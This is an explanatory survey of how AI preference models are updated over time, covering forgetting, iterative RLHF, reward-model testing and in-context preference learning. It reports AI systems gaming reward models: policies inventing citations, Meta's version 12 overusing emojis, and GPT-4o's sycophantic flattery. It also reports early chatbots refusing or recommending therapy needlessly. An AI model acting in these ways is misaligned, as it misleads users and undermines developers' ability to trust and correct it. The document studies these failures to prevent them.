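A neural network can forget what it learned from old answers even if no one chooses a discount factor. The same parameters affect a language model's responses on many topics, so training on new preferences can damage behaviour the model learned from old ones. Researchers call this catastrophic forgetting. *Continual Learning in Transition* (2026), a survey, cites evidence that training on one task after another weakens instruction following and safety behaviour. It also describes "spurious forgetting", in which a model stops applying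 knowledge it still has. Developers can largely prevent this by leaving the model's bottom layers unchanged.

Retraining on all the old and new data avoids most forgetting but takes more computation each time. *Beyond Static Models* (2026) describes the usual alternative as minimising the loss on current preferences plus λ times a penalty for moving away from earlier policies. A large λ makes old preferences influence the model for longer, much like a discount factor close to 1.

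Zhang, Gui and colleagues (2023), in *COPF*, described themselves as the first to study continual learning for alignment methods. Their program kept 1 per cent of the data from earlier tasks. *COPR* (Zhang, Gui and colleagues, 2025) develops the method further. For each new task t, it starts from a formula for the best policy:

π*ₜ(y | x) ∝ πₜ₋₁(y | x) × exp(rₜ(x, y) / β).

Here πₜ₋₁(y | x) is the probability that the previous policy gives response y to prompt x, rₜ is the reward under the new preferences, and β controls how far the policy should move. Calculating the exact probabilities would require summing over every possible response, so COPR considers only the responses that people have ranked. Suppose the previous policy gave two responses equal probability, and rₜ/β is 0.5 for the preferred response and −0.5 for the other. The target is 73 per cent for the preferred response and 27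 per cent for the rejected one. Training moves the policy towards this target, whereas DPO keeps widening the gap between the two responses.

COPR also stores some examples from each earlier task, with their target probabilities. During training on a new task, it measures how far the policy has moved from the old targets. If the mismatch exceeds a set limit, COPR gives the old task more weight, and it reduces that weight once the mismatch is back within the limit.

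The researchers trained a 7-billion-parameter language model on three tasks in turn: answering questions helpfully and harmlessly, summarising Reddit posts, and completing film reviews positively. Automatic models scored the responses from 0 to 1. The table gives the average final score and the average drop in scores on the first two tasks from their earlier best. Elastic weight consolidation limits changes to parameters that mattered for earlier tasks, and replay mixes in 5 per cent of the old data. CPPO is an earlier continual learning method based on reinforcement learning.

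| Method | Final average | Forgetting |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning on each task in turn | 0.720 | 0.043 |
| Fine-tuning with elastic weight consolidation | 0.736 | 0.013 |
| CPPO | 0.742 | 0.031 |
| DPO with replay | 0.758 | 0.024 |
| COPR | 0.778 | 0.019 |
| Retraining on all the data | 0.786 | – |

COPR came close to full retraining. Elastic weight consolidation forgot less but scored lower overall. Without the penalty for moving away from the old targets, COPR's average fell to 0.712 and its forgetting rose to 0.056. When ordinary replay replaced the penalty, the average was 0.752 and forgetting was 0.025.

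On a second benchmark, which divided 18 subject areas into three groups, CPPO had the higher average, at 0.890 against 0.877 for COPR. COPR forgot less, at 0.001 against 0.016. The reported variation in CPPO's average was 0.042, so the difference between the averages may not mean much. People also rated some responses in the main experiment, but they did this by amending GPT-4's ratings, so their judgments are less independent than if they had rated the responses from scratch.

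The three tasks in the main experiment do not conflict. Someone can want both good summaries and cheerful film reviews, so a method that retained everything was bound to do well. If users who once liked long summaries now want short ones, COPR's penalty would protect the outdated preference. *LifeAlign* (Li, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) makes the related criticism that CPPO and COPR were tested on too few tasks to represent real shifts in values.

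LifeAlign uses six datasets and protects old preferences in two ways. First, it gives less weight in training to comparisons that the model already gets right. If the model gives the preferred response a 90 per cent chance of winning, the program multiplies the usual loss by 0.01, compared with 0.81 if the chance is 10 per cent. Second, after each task it finds the part of the parameter change that overlaps with earlier changes, and shrinks that part before adding the rest to the model. Li and colleagues report better retention than existing methods.

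More recent work raises doubts about the second step. In *Beyond Uniform Forgetting*, Bhandari, Fay and colleagues (2026) trained an 8-billion-parameter model on one goal and then another, using DPO without replaying old data. They measured how often the model favoured the preferred response more strongly than the original model had, so a score of 50 per cent means no overall improvement.

| First goal, then second | Accuracy on the first goal before the second stage | After |
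|---|---|---|
| Harmless, then helpful (HH-RLHF data) | 67.0% | 61.4% |
| Helpful, then harmless (HH-RLHF data) | 66.1% | 55.4% |
| Harmless, then helpful (PKU-SafeRLHF data) | 95.6% | 95.9% |
| Helpful, then harmless (PKU-SafeRLHF data) | 67.3% | 57.4% |
| Verbose, then coherent | 86.1% | 80.1% |
| Coherent, then verbose | 66.0% | 57.0% |
| Follows instructions, then honest | 85.1% | 87.8% |
| Honest, then follows instructions | 82.4% | 84.1% |

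Forgetting depended on which goals were trained, their order and the strength of the training signal. Honesty and instruction following reinforced each other. When harmlessness training followed helpfulness training on the HH-RLHF data, the average for the helpfulness comparisons fell, but 39 per cent of them improved. The largest declines were in those the model had been most confident about.

In all eight cases, the second stage of training moved the parameters almost at right angles to the first. If that is typical, reducing the overlap with earlier changes would remove very little, and forgetting would continue. Bhandari and colleagues suggest that forgetting has indirect causes, such as the model no longer being trained on the old kind of data. They tested only one model and trained about 1 per cent of its parameters, so larger training runs may behave differently.

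### Which preferences should have authority

Even a perfect method for controlling forgetting would not settle what the agent should forget. Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, give the example of Alice, who has health problems. She asks an AI assistant to help her eat well and to refuse any future requests for unhealthy food. Later she tells it to disregard this and order fast food. The researchers compare eight objectives for such cases, which differ mainly in whether they rely on the judgement of the earlier Alice, the later Alice, or some other version of her.

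One option is to give authority to the earlier preferences. This respects commitments, which people often make because they expect to be tempted. However, it can prevent people from ever changing their minds. Carroll and colleagues adapt an example from the philosopher Derek Parfit, in which a man's greatest ambition is to be a poet, although he would dislike the life once he had it. An assistant that serves only his original ambition would urge him to become a poet and then keep him at it, however unhappy he was.

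The opposite position is to favour later preferences, either because the person who lives through each moment should judge it or because people judge better with hindsight. But later preferences aren't always wiser, and tiredness may explain some of the later answers in the kidney studies. Favouring later preferences can also reward an agent for changing what the person wants.

A third position is to use considered preferences, such as those a person would have without cognitive biases. This seems the most attractive in principle, since it could favor either Alice, depending on which had thought more carefully. But somebody has to decide what counts as careful thought, and a record of choices doesn't settle that.

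Carroll and colleagues also consider a more cautious rule, under which the agent takes an action only if every version of the person would find it at least as good as the agent doing nothing. When the versions disagree strongly, the agent may be unable to act at all. They find flaws in all eight objectives and doubt that any definitive answer exists, but point out that people manage to help each other acceptably without one.

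A forgetting rate helps determine whether a person's earlier or later preferences prevail, even if its designers did not intend it to. Suppose Alice chose salads over burgers twelve times and then burgers over salads six times. With a discount factor of 0.9, the model favours burgers because her recent answers count more. A factor of 1 weights all her answers equally, so the model favours salads, which she chose more often. COPR's penalty also favours earlier preferences. Son and colleagues explicitly treat present preferences as the most important, but add that once training ends, future users will be dealing with a model aligned to preferences from their past.

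A discount factor depends only on when people answered, not on how carefully they thought, so it cannot represent the third position. Alice's assistant would do better to discount her ordinary food choices but give her rule full weight until she deliberately cancels it. When she asks for fast food, the assistant could remind her of the rule and ask whether she wants to drop it or make one exception. Someone who believes in binding commitments would object that the later Alice still has the final say.

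## Updating reward models for language models in rounds

The film service can update a user's profile after every click, but language models take so much computation to update that developers usually train them in rounds. Li, Oh and Li (2025), in *General Exploratory Bonus for Optimistic Exploration in RLHF*, describe three steps in each round (RLHF stands for reinforcement learning from human feedback):

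1. Train the reward model on all the comparisons so far.
2. Train the policy to write responses that the reward model scores highly.
3. Have the updated policy write pairs of responses to new prompts, ask people which response in each pair is better, and add their answers to the data.

Offline learning stops after one round. Periodic learning starts a new round after each large batch of comparisons, and online learning starts one after each small batch. *Online Iterative Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with General Preference Model* (2024) calls the periodic version "iterative RLHF" to distinguish it from updating the policy after every comparison. *RLHF Deciphered* (2024) points out that repeating the process is expensive and slow.

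### How a rare error becomes common

Researchers update reward models in rounds mainly because the models are reliable only for responses similar to those people have already judged. Training changes the policy's responses, favouring those that score highly. If the reward model overrates some unusual kind of response, training makes that kind more common, which researchers call exploiting the reward model.

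The usual training objective includes some protection against it:

average reward − β × KL(policy, reference model).

The reference model is normally the language model as it was before this training. KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far the policy has moved from the reference model, and β sets the penalty for moving. As with COPR's target, the best policy under this objective comes from multiplying each response's probability under the reference model by exp(r/β), where r is the reward, and then rescaling so that the probabilities sum to 1.

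Suppose that one response in 10,000 cites a source that doesn't exist. The reward model scores these responses 5 points above all the others because they look well researched, although people who checked the source would prefer the others. An initial set of 5,000 comparisons contains 10,000 responses, so it probably includes only one or two that cite an invented source, too few to correct the error. The best policy cites invented sources in 1.5 per cent of its responses when β is 1 and in 69 per cent when β is 0.5.

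A second round of comparisons makes the error much easier to correct. If people compare 1,000 pairs of responses from the policy that cites invented sources 69 per cent of the time, about 430 pairs will contain one response with an invented source and one without. There are so many of these pairs because training made the error common. But they help correct the reward model only if the people comparing the responses notice that the source is invented. If the invented source impresses them too, the new comparisons will reinforce the reward model's mistake.

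### Evidence from games and early chatbots

*Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) ran the three steps in parallel, mostly on simulated robots and Atari games. People compared one- to two-second clips of the agent's behaviour. The reward model learned from their answers while the agent was still practising, so people kept seeing new clips of what the agent had just learned to do.

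The researchers also tested training the reward model only on comparisons from the beginning of training. In the table-tennis game Pong, the agent sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to score any, which led to extremely long rallies that repeated the same sequence of moves. The reward model had learned only part of what mattered in the game from the early clips, and the agent then maximised that part. The answers in these tests were simulated from the game's true score, so human error can't explain the result.

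Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022), in *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, found a similar problem in chatbots at Anthropic. They divided their comparisons in half and trained a separate reward model on each half. They then trained the policy against the first reward model and used the second only to score it. Their scores agreed early in training, but later the first reward model scored the policy higher than the second did. The gap indicates that the policy had learned to exploit errors particular to the first reward model. It may understate the problem, because two reward models trained on similar data can share errors.

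Bai and colleagues attributed the problem to having too few comparisons between high-scoring responses. They therefore generated new responses with their best policies, asked people to compare them, and trained new reward models and policies on the old and new data together. Training tends to make a policy's responses less varied, so they collected responses from several versions of the policy at once.

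To test whether the new comparisons were better or just more numerous, they trained two policies on datasets of equal size. One dataset had about 44,000 comparisons of responses from early models. The other had about 15,000 of those, 15,000 from models that wrote several responses and kept the one with the highest score, and 15,000 from policies trained in earlier rounds. People clearly preferred the policy trained on the mixture. The comparisons also became harder to predict as the responses improved. The final reward model was 74 per cent accurate on comparisons from the early models, 70 per cent on those from models that kept their highest-scoring response, and 67 per cent on those from the trained policies.

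More rounds of comparisons don't help if people are asked the wrong question. Some of the team's early policies gave the same exaggerated response to anything sensitive, such as recommending therapy to users who expressed any displeasure. For harmful requests, the team had asked people to pick the more harmful of two responses. The reward model learned from these comparisons what to avoid, but not what a good response to a difficult request looked like, and policies could easily score high by refusing. Training on more helpfulness prompts partly solved the problem. The researchers also planned to ask people for the best response instead of the worst.

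Repeated training can help even when people supply no new answers. Zhang, Zhou and Cai (2026), in *Towards Bridging the Gap Between Offline and Iterative Alignment via Preference Distillation*, compared ordinary DPO, which has no separate reward model, with a version that repeatedly generates new responses. In the repeated version, a reward model trained on the original comparisons judged the new responses, and the results were better than with ordinary DPO. The researchers attribute much of the difference to the reward model, which judged new responses more accurately than DPO's policy did. They then used such a model to improve offline training directly, which worked about as well as the repeated version and took about 42 per cent less time.

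This suggests that some of the benefit credited to repeated rounds is available without them. However, the controlled experiments used models of at most 2.8 billion parameters, with another reward model in place of the human judge. A reward model trained only on the original comparisons also has no data on whether people dislike what the policy has since learned to do.

### Updating after every 64 comparisons

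If each round corrects the reward model's latest errors, shorter rounds should reduce the total number of comparisons needed. In *Efficient Exploration at Scale*, Asghari, Chute and colleagues (2026) tested this at Google DeepMind by comparing four methods with Gemma, a language model with 9 billion parameters. For each of 200,000 training prompts, they collected one choice between two responses, in batches of 64.

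| Method | When it updates the language model | Which responses it asks about |
|---|---|---|
| Offline | Once all the choices are in | Two random responses from the original model |
| Periodic | After every 25,600 choices, starting again from the original model | Two random responses from the latest model |
| Online | After every 64 choices | Two chosen at random from 16 by the latest model |
| Information-directed | After every 64 choices | The two of the 16 whose predicted comparison is most uncertain |

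Periodic training takes more compute as the rounds get shorter, because each round trains a new reward model and policy from scratch. The online method instead slightly adjusts the existing models. It also uses the reward model to score many responses that nobody has compared. After each batch, for example, it trains the policy on the highest-scoring and lowest-scoring of the 16 responses to each prompt.

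Earlier online methods tended to improve for a while and then collapse. The researchers prevented this with a small change to the training signal. When the policy learns from a pair of responses a and b, the signal for a is

P(a ≻ b) − 1/2 + ε,

where P(a ≻ b) is the reward model's prediction that a would win. A positive signal makes a more probable, and a negative one makes it less probable. The researchers call ε an "affirmative nudge". Suppose the prediction is 70 per cent. Without the nudge, the signals are +0.2 for a and −0.2 for b. With a nudge of 0.05, they become +0.25 and −0.15, so the policy learns a little more from the good response than from the bad one.

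This may help because making one response less probable makes all the others more probable, including nonsense, whereas making a response more probable reinforces text that the model could already write. Stopping earlier or training more slowly also prevented the collapse, but both gave worse results than the nudge. The program also penalised the policy for moving away from a running average of its recent versions, which limits sudden changes but still allows large ones over time.

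The information-directed method adds an ensemble of 100 small networks to the reward model. They all use the same large network to process the text, so together they increase the number of parameters by less than 5 per cent. Each starts with different random values and includes a part that training never changes. As answers come in, their predictions move closer together on familiar kinds of response but can still differ on unfamiliar ones.

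For each prompt, the program calculates each network's prediction for all 120 possible pairs of the 16 responses and asks about the pair whose predictions vary most. If all 100 networks give one response a 50 per cent chance of winning, the variance is zero, and the program treats the answer as likely to add little information. If half of them predict 90 per cent and half predict 10 per cent, the variance is 0.16. The variance serves the same purpose as information gain. For one prompt about whether a comment was positive or negative, the pair with the lowest variance was "Positive." and "Positive sentiment.", and the pair with the highest was "positive" and "Neutral."

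In 2017, Christiano and colleagues tried a similar method with only three reward models, and on some tasks it did worse than choosing questions at random. The new results are much better. The information-directed method needed fewer than 20,000 choices to match offline training on 200,000. The periodic and online methods also beat offline training, but only the information-directed method, which chose its questions, achieved this tenfold reduction.

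All these experiments simulated human choices with another reward model, built on Google's larger Gemini 1.5 Pro and trained on real people's choices. This simulator scored the two responses and picked one at random with the Bradley–Terry probabilities. The experiments also used it to evaluate the results, by estimating how often each trained model would beat the original one on 1,000 new prompts.

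The researchers argue that Gemini's judgements are more complex than anything the smaller Gemma models could represent, so the results are more likely to apply to real people. This is reasonable, but the simulator was also unusually easy to learn from. Its preferences never changed, it never got tired, and its errors were exactly the kind the reward model assumed. If the simulator overrates some kind of response, a policy that learns to write such responses gets a higher grade. The experiment is therefore good evidence that the method learns one judge's preferences efficiently, but not that people would like the result.

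The paper's headline claim is a thousandfold saving, with one million choices doing the work of a billion. This comes from fitting a curve to the win rates and extending it. The curve is

w(n) = 1 − 0.5 × (n/a)^(−b),

where w is the win rate after n choices, and a and b are fitted separately for each method. It assumes that the win rate approaches 100 per cent as the number of choices grows. The offline curve also has to hold for 5,000 times as many choices as the experiment used. The tenfold saving is a measurement, while the thousandfold one is a guess about a range that nobody has tested.

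Choosing well among 16 responses also can't help if none of them is any good. If the best kind of response has a probability of one in 10,000, there is a 0.16 per cent chance that it appears among the 16. Some researchers have tried to solve this by adding a bonus to the reward when a response is unexplored. Li, Oh and Li prove that a common form of this bonus has no effect with the usual Kullback–Leibler penalty, because training produces the same set of policies with or without it. They propose a different bonus that is larger for responses the reference model rarely writes, and report better results with it than with no bonus.

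### Reward models in a product with real users

*CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026) provides evidence from real users, which the DeepMind experiment lacks. It describes 15 versions of the model behind Meta's chatbots on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger, which play characters created by users. For each version, the team selected conversations from recent traffic, filtered them for privacy and safety, and paid annotators to compare alternative responses. The team used these comparisons to train new reward models, which helped to train the next version.

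The team tested each reward model on four batches of comparisons collected between September and December 2024. Each model had trained on all the batches up to its date. The table gives each model's accuracy on comparisons where annotators judged the last response in a recorded conversation.

| Reward model | September batch | October batch | November batch | December batch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
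| September | 72.5% | 57.2% | 55.8% | 57.5% |
| October | 71.5% | 72.1% | 55.7% | 55.5% |
| November | 73.2% | 74.3% | 72.5% | 61.9% |
| December | 74.2% | 73.5% | 75.4% | 74.2% |

The September model predicted September's comparisons fairly well, but was only 57.2 per cent accurate on October's, where guessing would score 50. Retraining raised accuracy on October's batch to 72.1 per cent. When the annotators themselves chatted with the characters, accuracy on future batches was only 50 to 55 per cent. A month-old reward model thus predicted new comparisons poorly, though changes in the language model may not be the only cause, since the team also added features and adjusted its questions to annotators between batches.

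The table also shows that the reward models stayed accurate on earlier comparisons as they were trained on new ones. The December model did slightly better on September's batch than the September model had. If annotators' preferences had changed sharply during these months, fitting the new comparisons should have made the old ones harder to predict. Nie and colleagues attribute this stability to keeping the annotation guidelines as consistent as possible.

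In an experiment on live users, the team trained the same starting model on two sets of prompts, one from conversations with the latest version of the model and the other from conversations with earlier versions. Training on the recent prompts led to 10.6 per cent more engagement per active user and 1.6 per cent more on a measure of how regularly people used the product. This is unusually direct evidence for keeping the training data up to date, because it comes from real users' behaviour instead of a reward model's scores.

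Version 12 shows how the process can go wrong. On users' conversations, the reward model scored its responses higher than those of the previous version 70.7 per cent of the time, compared with 50 to 65 per cent for successful versions. On conversations from internal testing, the figure was only 43.7 per cent. When the team released version 12 to some users, engagement per active user fell by 2.9 per cent. Version 12 also used emojis much more often. The team concluded that the policy had exploited the reward model, and now treats a win rate above 65 per cent as a warning. That threshold comes from a few versions of one product, so other developers would need to find their own.

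Engagement is also a questionable goal. The team measured how often and how much people used the chatbots, but people who use a chatbot more don't necessarily think the time was well spent. YouTube's viewing time has the same weakness. The experiments show that repeated updates can raise engagement, but they don't show that the updates bring a model closer to what users would want on reflection.

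Nie and colleagues relied mainly on paid annotators' comparisons because users' own reactions, such as thumbs-up and emojis, remained noisy even after extensive filtering. They used only two of the reactions they tested, and only to help select training examples: whether the user would continue the conversation and whether the user would give a thumbs-up.

### The GPT-4o update

In April 2025, OpenAI gave users' reactions a more direct role in an update to GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT, and the model became noticeably sycophantic. Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* describes sycophancy as the pursuit of human approval, often through responses that look better to the people judging them but aren't. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act impulsively.

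OpenAI trains its models on several reward signals at once, such as correctness, safety and whether users like the responses. The update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings in ChatGPT. OpenAI believes that this and other changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

Training can start to favour flattering responses even if the main signal stays the same. Suppose the main signal scores an honest response 1 point above a flattering one, while user ratings score the flattering one 2 points higher. If the main signal has 80 per cent of the weight and the ratings have 20, the honest response leads by 0.4 points. If the split changes to 60 and 40, the flattering response leads by 0.2.

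OpenAI called its explanation an early assessment and did not blame the ratings alone. The update also changed how the model used memory and more recent data. Each change had looked beneficial by itself. In *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, a shorter account of the same events, the company said it had focused too much on short-term feedback and had not fully considered how people's use of ChatGPT changes over time.

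Before the release, OpenAI's standard evaluations of the update looked good, and the small group of users who tried the new model seemed to like it. Some expert testers said that the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but none of the tests required for release measured sycophancy. OpenAI chose the favourable results over the testers' impressions and released the model, a decision it later called "the wrong call".

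The rollout began on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. By Sunday it was clear that the model was not behaving as intended. OpenAI changed the model's system prompt that night to reduce the problem, and began returning to the earlier version on Monday.

This failure differs from the one in Pong, where the reward model got the goal wrong because its training data covered too little of the game, and more comparisons would have corrected it. A reward model trained on thumbs-up ratings could predict them perfectly and still encourage flattery, because people sometimes reward it. Collecting more ratings in the next round would strengthen that tendency. The small trial before release was also unlikely to reveal this bias, because it relied partly on whether users liked the responses.

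### What to check before replacing the old model

Developers should keep some comparisons from every batch out of training and use them to test both the old and new reward models. The new model should do clearly better than the old one on the latest batch and about as well on earlier batches. If accuracy on an earlier batch falls, the update may have erased something the model had learned, or people's preferences may have changed. Asking people some of the old questions again can help show which happened.

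Each important goal needs its own test set, because an average can hide a serious failure. Bai and colleagues found that a reward model trained only on helpfulness did far worse than random guessing on comparisons about harmlessness, and vice versa. Each set must also be large enough to detect small differences between reward models. With 1,000 comparisons, a measured accuracy of 74 per cent has a margin of error of almost 3 percentage points either way, so a 1-point difference could easily be chance.

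Careless or inconsistent answers in the test set can conceal a real improvement. Nie and colleagues had three annotators judge the same pairs of responses. When they tested a reward model against one annotator's answer, chosen at random, training appeared to raise its accuracy only from 59.0 to 60.2 per cent. On the pairs where all three annotators agreed, the same training raised it from 66.8 to 71.0 per cent. Repeated judgements are therefore particularly useful for testing, even if developers can't afford them for all the training data. Testing only on unanimous pairs would leave out the questions people really disagree on, so developers should report both figures.

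Accuracy depends only on which response scores higher, but training the policy also depends on the size of the difference. Developers therefore need to check calibration, or whether the predicted probabilities match how often people choose each response. They can use the held-out comparisons for this, much as the film service can check its predictions against a user's repeated choices. If the reward model is overconfident, training will push the policy toward differences that people barely care about.

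This check should concentrate on high-scoring responses from the new policy. Bai and colleagues' reward models were well calibrated on data like their training data, yet people's ratings of the trained policies didn't match the models' predictions. Developers can look for the same problem with less effort by using a second reward model, trained on different comparisons and never used to train the policy. If the first model's scores keep rising while the second model's scores flatten or fall, they should stop training or collect new comparisons. Version 12 had a win rate of 70.7 per cent on one set of conversations and 43.7 per cent on another, which would have been a good reason to wait.

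A language model trained with a good reward model can still turn out badly, so people should also compare the old and new language models directly. In longer conversations, the earlier messages can give one model an advantage. Meta's annotators saw a response from each model at every turn, and the program continued the conversation with one of the two at random, regardless of which one the annotator preferred.

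Direct comparisons would not necessarily have stopped the GPT-4o update, because users liked it. Developers need separate tests for behaviour they have decided to avoid but people may reward. To test for sycophancy, they could ask the model the same factual question twice, confidently stating a different opinion each time, and check whether its answer changes to match. They could also describe a reckless plan and see whether the model encourages it. Meta used fixed rules or another language model to track needless refusals, preachy responses, repeated phrases and emojis.

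Developers should run all these tests on the final combination of changes, since OpenAI's changes had each looked good separately. If the combination fails, removing one change at a time can show which ones contributed. They should also decide in advance who can stop a release, and on what evidence. After the rollback, OpenAI committed to blocking releases over problems such as deception or personality, even when the evidence is a tester's judgement and user trials look good. It also planned to let some volunteers try new models earlier.

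No set of tests covers every behaviour, so developers should keep the old model available after replacing it. A gradual release limits how many people a missed problem affects. OpenAI completed its rollout in about a day, when 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week, and took about another 24 hours to fully restore the earlier version.

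## Tracking one user's preferences within a conversation

A language model can adapt to a user within a conversation without any training, because the user's earlier messages are part of its context, the text it processes before writing each response. Products with memory also save notes about the user and add them to the context of later conversations. Retraining a reward model, by contrast, changes a chatbot for everyone, so developers can't do it each time one person mentions a film they liked.

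Training a reward model on the answer c ≻ a changes its parameters to make that answer more probable. A chatbot's parameters stay the same when a user says they preferred the comedy to the arthouse film. The message affects only that user's conversations, and it stops affecting them if the software deletes it. It may have no effect at all, because how the model responds to new evidence depends on its earlier training.

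### What counts as a correct update

A language model can update correctly even if it doesn't store a posterior. Suppose half of a service's users are comedy fans, who pick comedies 90 per cent of the time, and half are arthouse fans, who pick them 10 per cent of the time. A new user picks a comedy. By Bayes' rule, the chance that they are a comedy fan is now 90 per cent, so the chance that they pick a comedy next time is 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1, or 82 per cent. A language model that predicts 82 per cent has updated correctly, even if nothing inside it represents the 90 per cent.

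*Everything Is Prediction*, which treats machine learning as a form of Bayesian inference, describes two tests that need only the model's predictions. The first is exchangeability, meaning that the order of the answers makes no difference. In the example, choosing a comedy and then an arthouse film should return the prediction to 50 per cent, and so should choosing them in the reverse order. The second is the martingale property, meaning that the current prediction must equal the average of the predictions the model would make after each possible next answer, weighted by how probable those answers are. In the example, the prediction is 50 per cent before the user's first choice and equally likely to be 82 or 18 per cent afterwards, which averages to 50. Language models pass these tests only partially.

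Passing both tests doesn't show that a model is learning, since one that always predicts 50 per cent also passes. Exchangeability is also the wrong standard if the user's tastes are changing. To measure learning, researchers need a task for which they can calculate the ideal predictions.

### Recommending flights to simulated users

In *Bayesian Teaching Enables Probabilistic Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Qiu, Sha and colleagues (2025) built a task of this kind. In each of five rounds, a language model recommends one of three flights, which differ in departure time, duration, number of stops and price. The simulated user then reveals which flight they prefer. For each feature, a user strongly or weakly prefers high or low values, or has no preference. Excluding the user with no preference on any feature leaves 624 possible users. After each round, the researchers tested the models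 on 100 new sets of three flights.

They compared the models with a program they call the Bayesian Assistant. It starts with all 624 users equally probable, discards those who would have chosen a different flight, and recommends the flight that best fits the average preferences of the rest. Discarding is safe here because the simulated users never make mistakes. Random guessing would score 33 per cent.

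| | Accuracy after round 1 | Accuracy after round 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 9B | 37% | 37% |
| Gemma 2 27B | 37% | 40% |
| Llama 3 8B | 36% | 38% |
| Llama 3 70B | 45% | 58% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 37% | 37% |
| Qwen 2.5 32B | 42% | 49% |
| GPT-4.1 Mini | 40% | 42% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 45% | 51% |
| People (48 of the users) | 39% | 47% |
| Bayesian Assistant | 58% | 81% |

Most of the models learned little after the first round. Llama 3 70B was the main exception, gaining 13 points compared with the Bayesian Assistant's 23. Neither asking the models to reason step by step nor extending the task to 30 rounds helped much. Google Research's *Teaching LLMs to reason like Bayesians* explains that untrained models often fall back on simple rules, such as assuming everyone wants the cheapest option.

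These models are now old, and newer ones may do better. *Using Cognitive Models to Improve Language Model Simulation of Human Persuasion Games* (2026) reports that models including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4 approximated Bayesian updating well without extra training, but still departed from it in predictable ways, even when told to follow it. *Why Do LLMs Struggle in Strategic Play?* (2026) found that in strategic games, models' updates agreed less with Bayes' rule as the interaction went on, which would be a problem for an assistant that talks to someone for months.

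### Training on an ideal assistant's guesses

Qiu and colleagues then trained three of the smaller models on 6,240 example conversations, in two versions. In one, the assistant always recommended the flight the user preferred. In the other, the examples came from the Bayesian Assistant, which is often wrong in early rounds. The researchers call the second version Bayesian teaching. The table shows accuracy after the last round on flights and on two tasks the models had not trained on.

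| Task | Model | Untrained | Trained on correct answers | Trained on the Bayesian Assistant's guesses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flights | Gemma 2 9B | 37% | 61% | 76% |
| | Llama 3 8B | 38% | 62% | 75% |
| | Qwen 2.5 7B | 37% | 53% | 68% |
| Hotels | Gemma 2 9B | 37% | 53% | 66% |
| | Llama 3 8B | 41% | 56% | 65% |
| | Qwen 2.5 7B | 36% | 48% | 59% |
| Web shopping | Gemma 2 9B | 54% | 61% | 73% |
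| | Llama 3 8B | 59% | 63% | 70% |
| | Qwen 2.5 7B | 43% | 66% | 69% |

The model learns better from the Bayesian Assistant's educated guesses than from correct answers. The likely reason is that the guesses depend only on the choices so far, while the correct answer after one round depends on preferences that the conversation hasn't revealed, so the model can't learn any rule that produces it.

The shopping result matters most in practice because it involved real products with written descriptions, for which it would be hard to list every possible preference and build an exact Bayesian program. Training directly on shopping conversations worked even better, but developers often don't have such data.

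The researchers also tested the models on choices made by 500 people. Every method did worse than with simulated users, because people's choices didn't always match the preferences they had stated. The models trained by Bayesian teaching improved over the rounds and beat the Bayesian Assistant. Qiu and colleagues take this as a sign that language models handle inconsistent choices better. However, their Bayesian Assistant treated every choice as error-free, so a version that allowed for mistakes might have done as well. The untrained models didn't improve, but they were surprisingly accurate from the start because most people want similar things from a flight.

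Tsvilodub, Waldis and colleagues (2026), in *Bayesian Fine-tuning Yields Language Models that are as Bayesian as their Beliefs Allow*, looked inside the same trained models to see whether they had learned more than imitation. Gemma's recommendations matched the Bayesian Assistant's 84 per cent of the time after Bayesian teaching and 69 per cent after training on correct answers. Shuffling the earlier rounds made no significant difference to either result. The researchers could partly infer the probabilities that the Bayesian Assistant would give to each preference from the activity in Gemma's middle layers. When they copied these internal beliefs from the Bayesian-taught version into the version trained on correct answers, its recommendations improved but did not reach the Bayesian-taught version's level. Bayesian teaching therefore seems to have improved both the model's beliefs and its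 use of them.

### Turning a conversation into a reward model

Users can also explain their choices, which gives a language model evidence that a comparison lacks. *Reflective Verbal Reward Design for Pluralistic Alignment* (Blair, Larson and Law, 2025) used such explanations to build a reward model for each of 30 people across two studies. In one, 21 people judged whether an agent gathering apples on a grid was behaving respectfully towards the other agents. In the other, nine people decided what a self-driving car should do when every option would harm someone.

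The system works in four steps:

1. It sorts examples of behaviour into groups, and the user judges a typical example from each and explains why.
2. A language model suggests which features the user seems to rely on and which others they might consider. The user responds, and can revise their earlier judgements.
3. The system asks about the example it is least sure of. If the language model gives "respectful" 55 per cent and "disrespectful" 45, the uncertainty score is 1 − (0.55 − 0.45), or 0.9.
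4. The whole conversation goes into the language model's context, and the model judges new behaviour as this user would.

The result is called a verbal reward model, and building it changes no parameters. The researchers compared it with a similar system that used the user's explained examples without the reflective exchange. Reflection raised accuracy from 59 to 68 per cent in the first study and from 53 to 65 per cent in the second.

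With ordinary training, a small neural network given 30 labels from each person reached 59 per cent accuracy in the first study and 79 per cent in the second. Conversations in the second study took about 18 minutes on average, while labelling 50 scenarios took about 12, so collecting 30 labels would have taken less time than the conversation and produced a more accurate model. The dialogue seems most useful when people define a value in very different ways, as participants did with the value "respect".

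Part of the gain may also come from the conversation changing people's minds. Participants labelled the test scenarios after the dialogue, and several had revised their idea of respect in response to the system's suggestions. They may have reached a more considered view or adopted the language model's categories, which would make their labels easier for the model to predict. The system ran on GPT-3.5, so a current model might give different results.

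### When the user's preferences change

A user may tell a chatbot that their tastes have changed, or only mention something that implies it. *Do LLMs Recognize Your Preferences?* (2025) tests preferences that users state directly, reveal through choices or mention in passing. *When Context Changes* (2026) builds on that paper's material with 1,200 dialogues in which users explicitly update their preferences about meals, music or learning while the old versions remain in the context. *STALE* (2026) tests whether models detect when a new observation invalidates an old memory without mentioning it.

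*HorizonBench* (Li, Paranjape and colleagues, 2026) measures how often models follow a user's outdated preference. It contains six months of generated conversation for each of 360 simulated users. One user likes Socratic discussion until she becomes a chief executive, when she starts to prefer direct advice. She mentions the new job but not her new preference. The model later has to choose the response that suits her best from five options, one of which fits her old preference.

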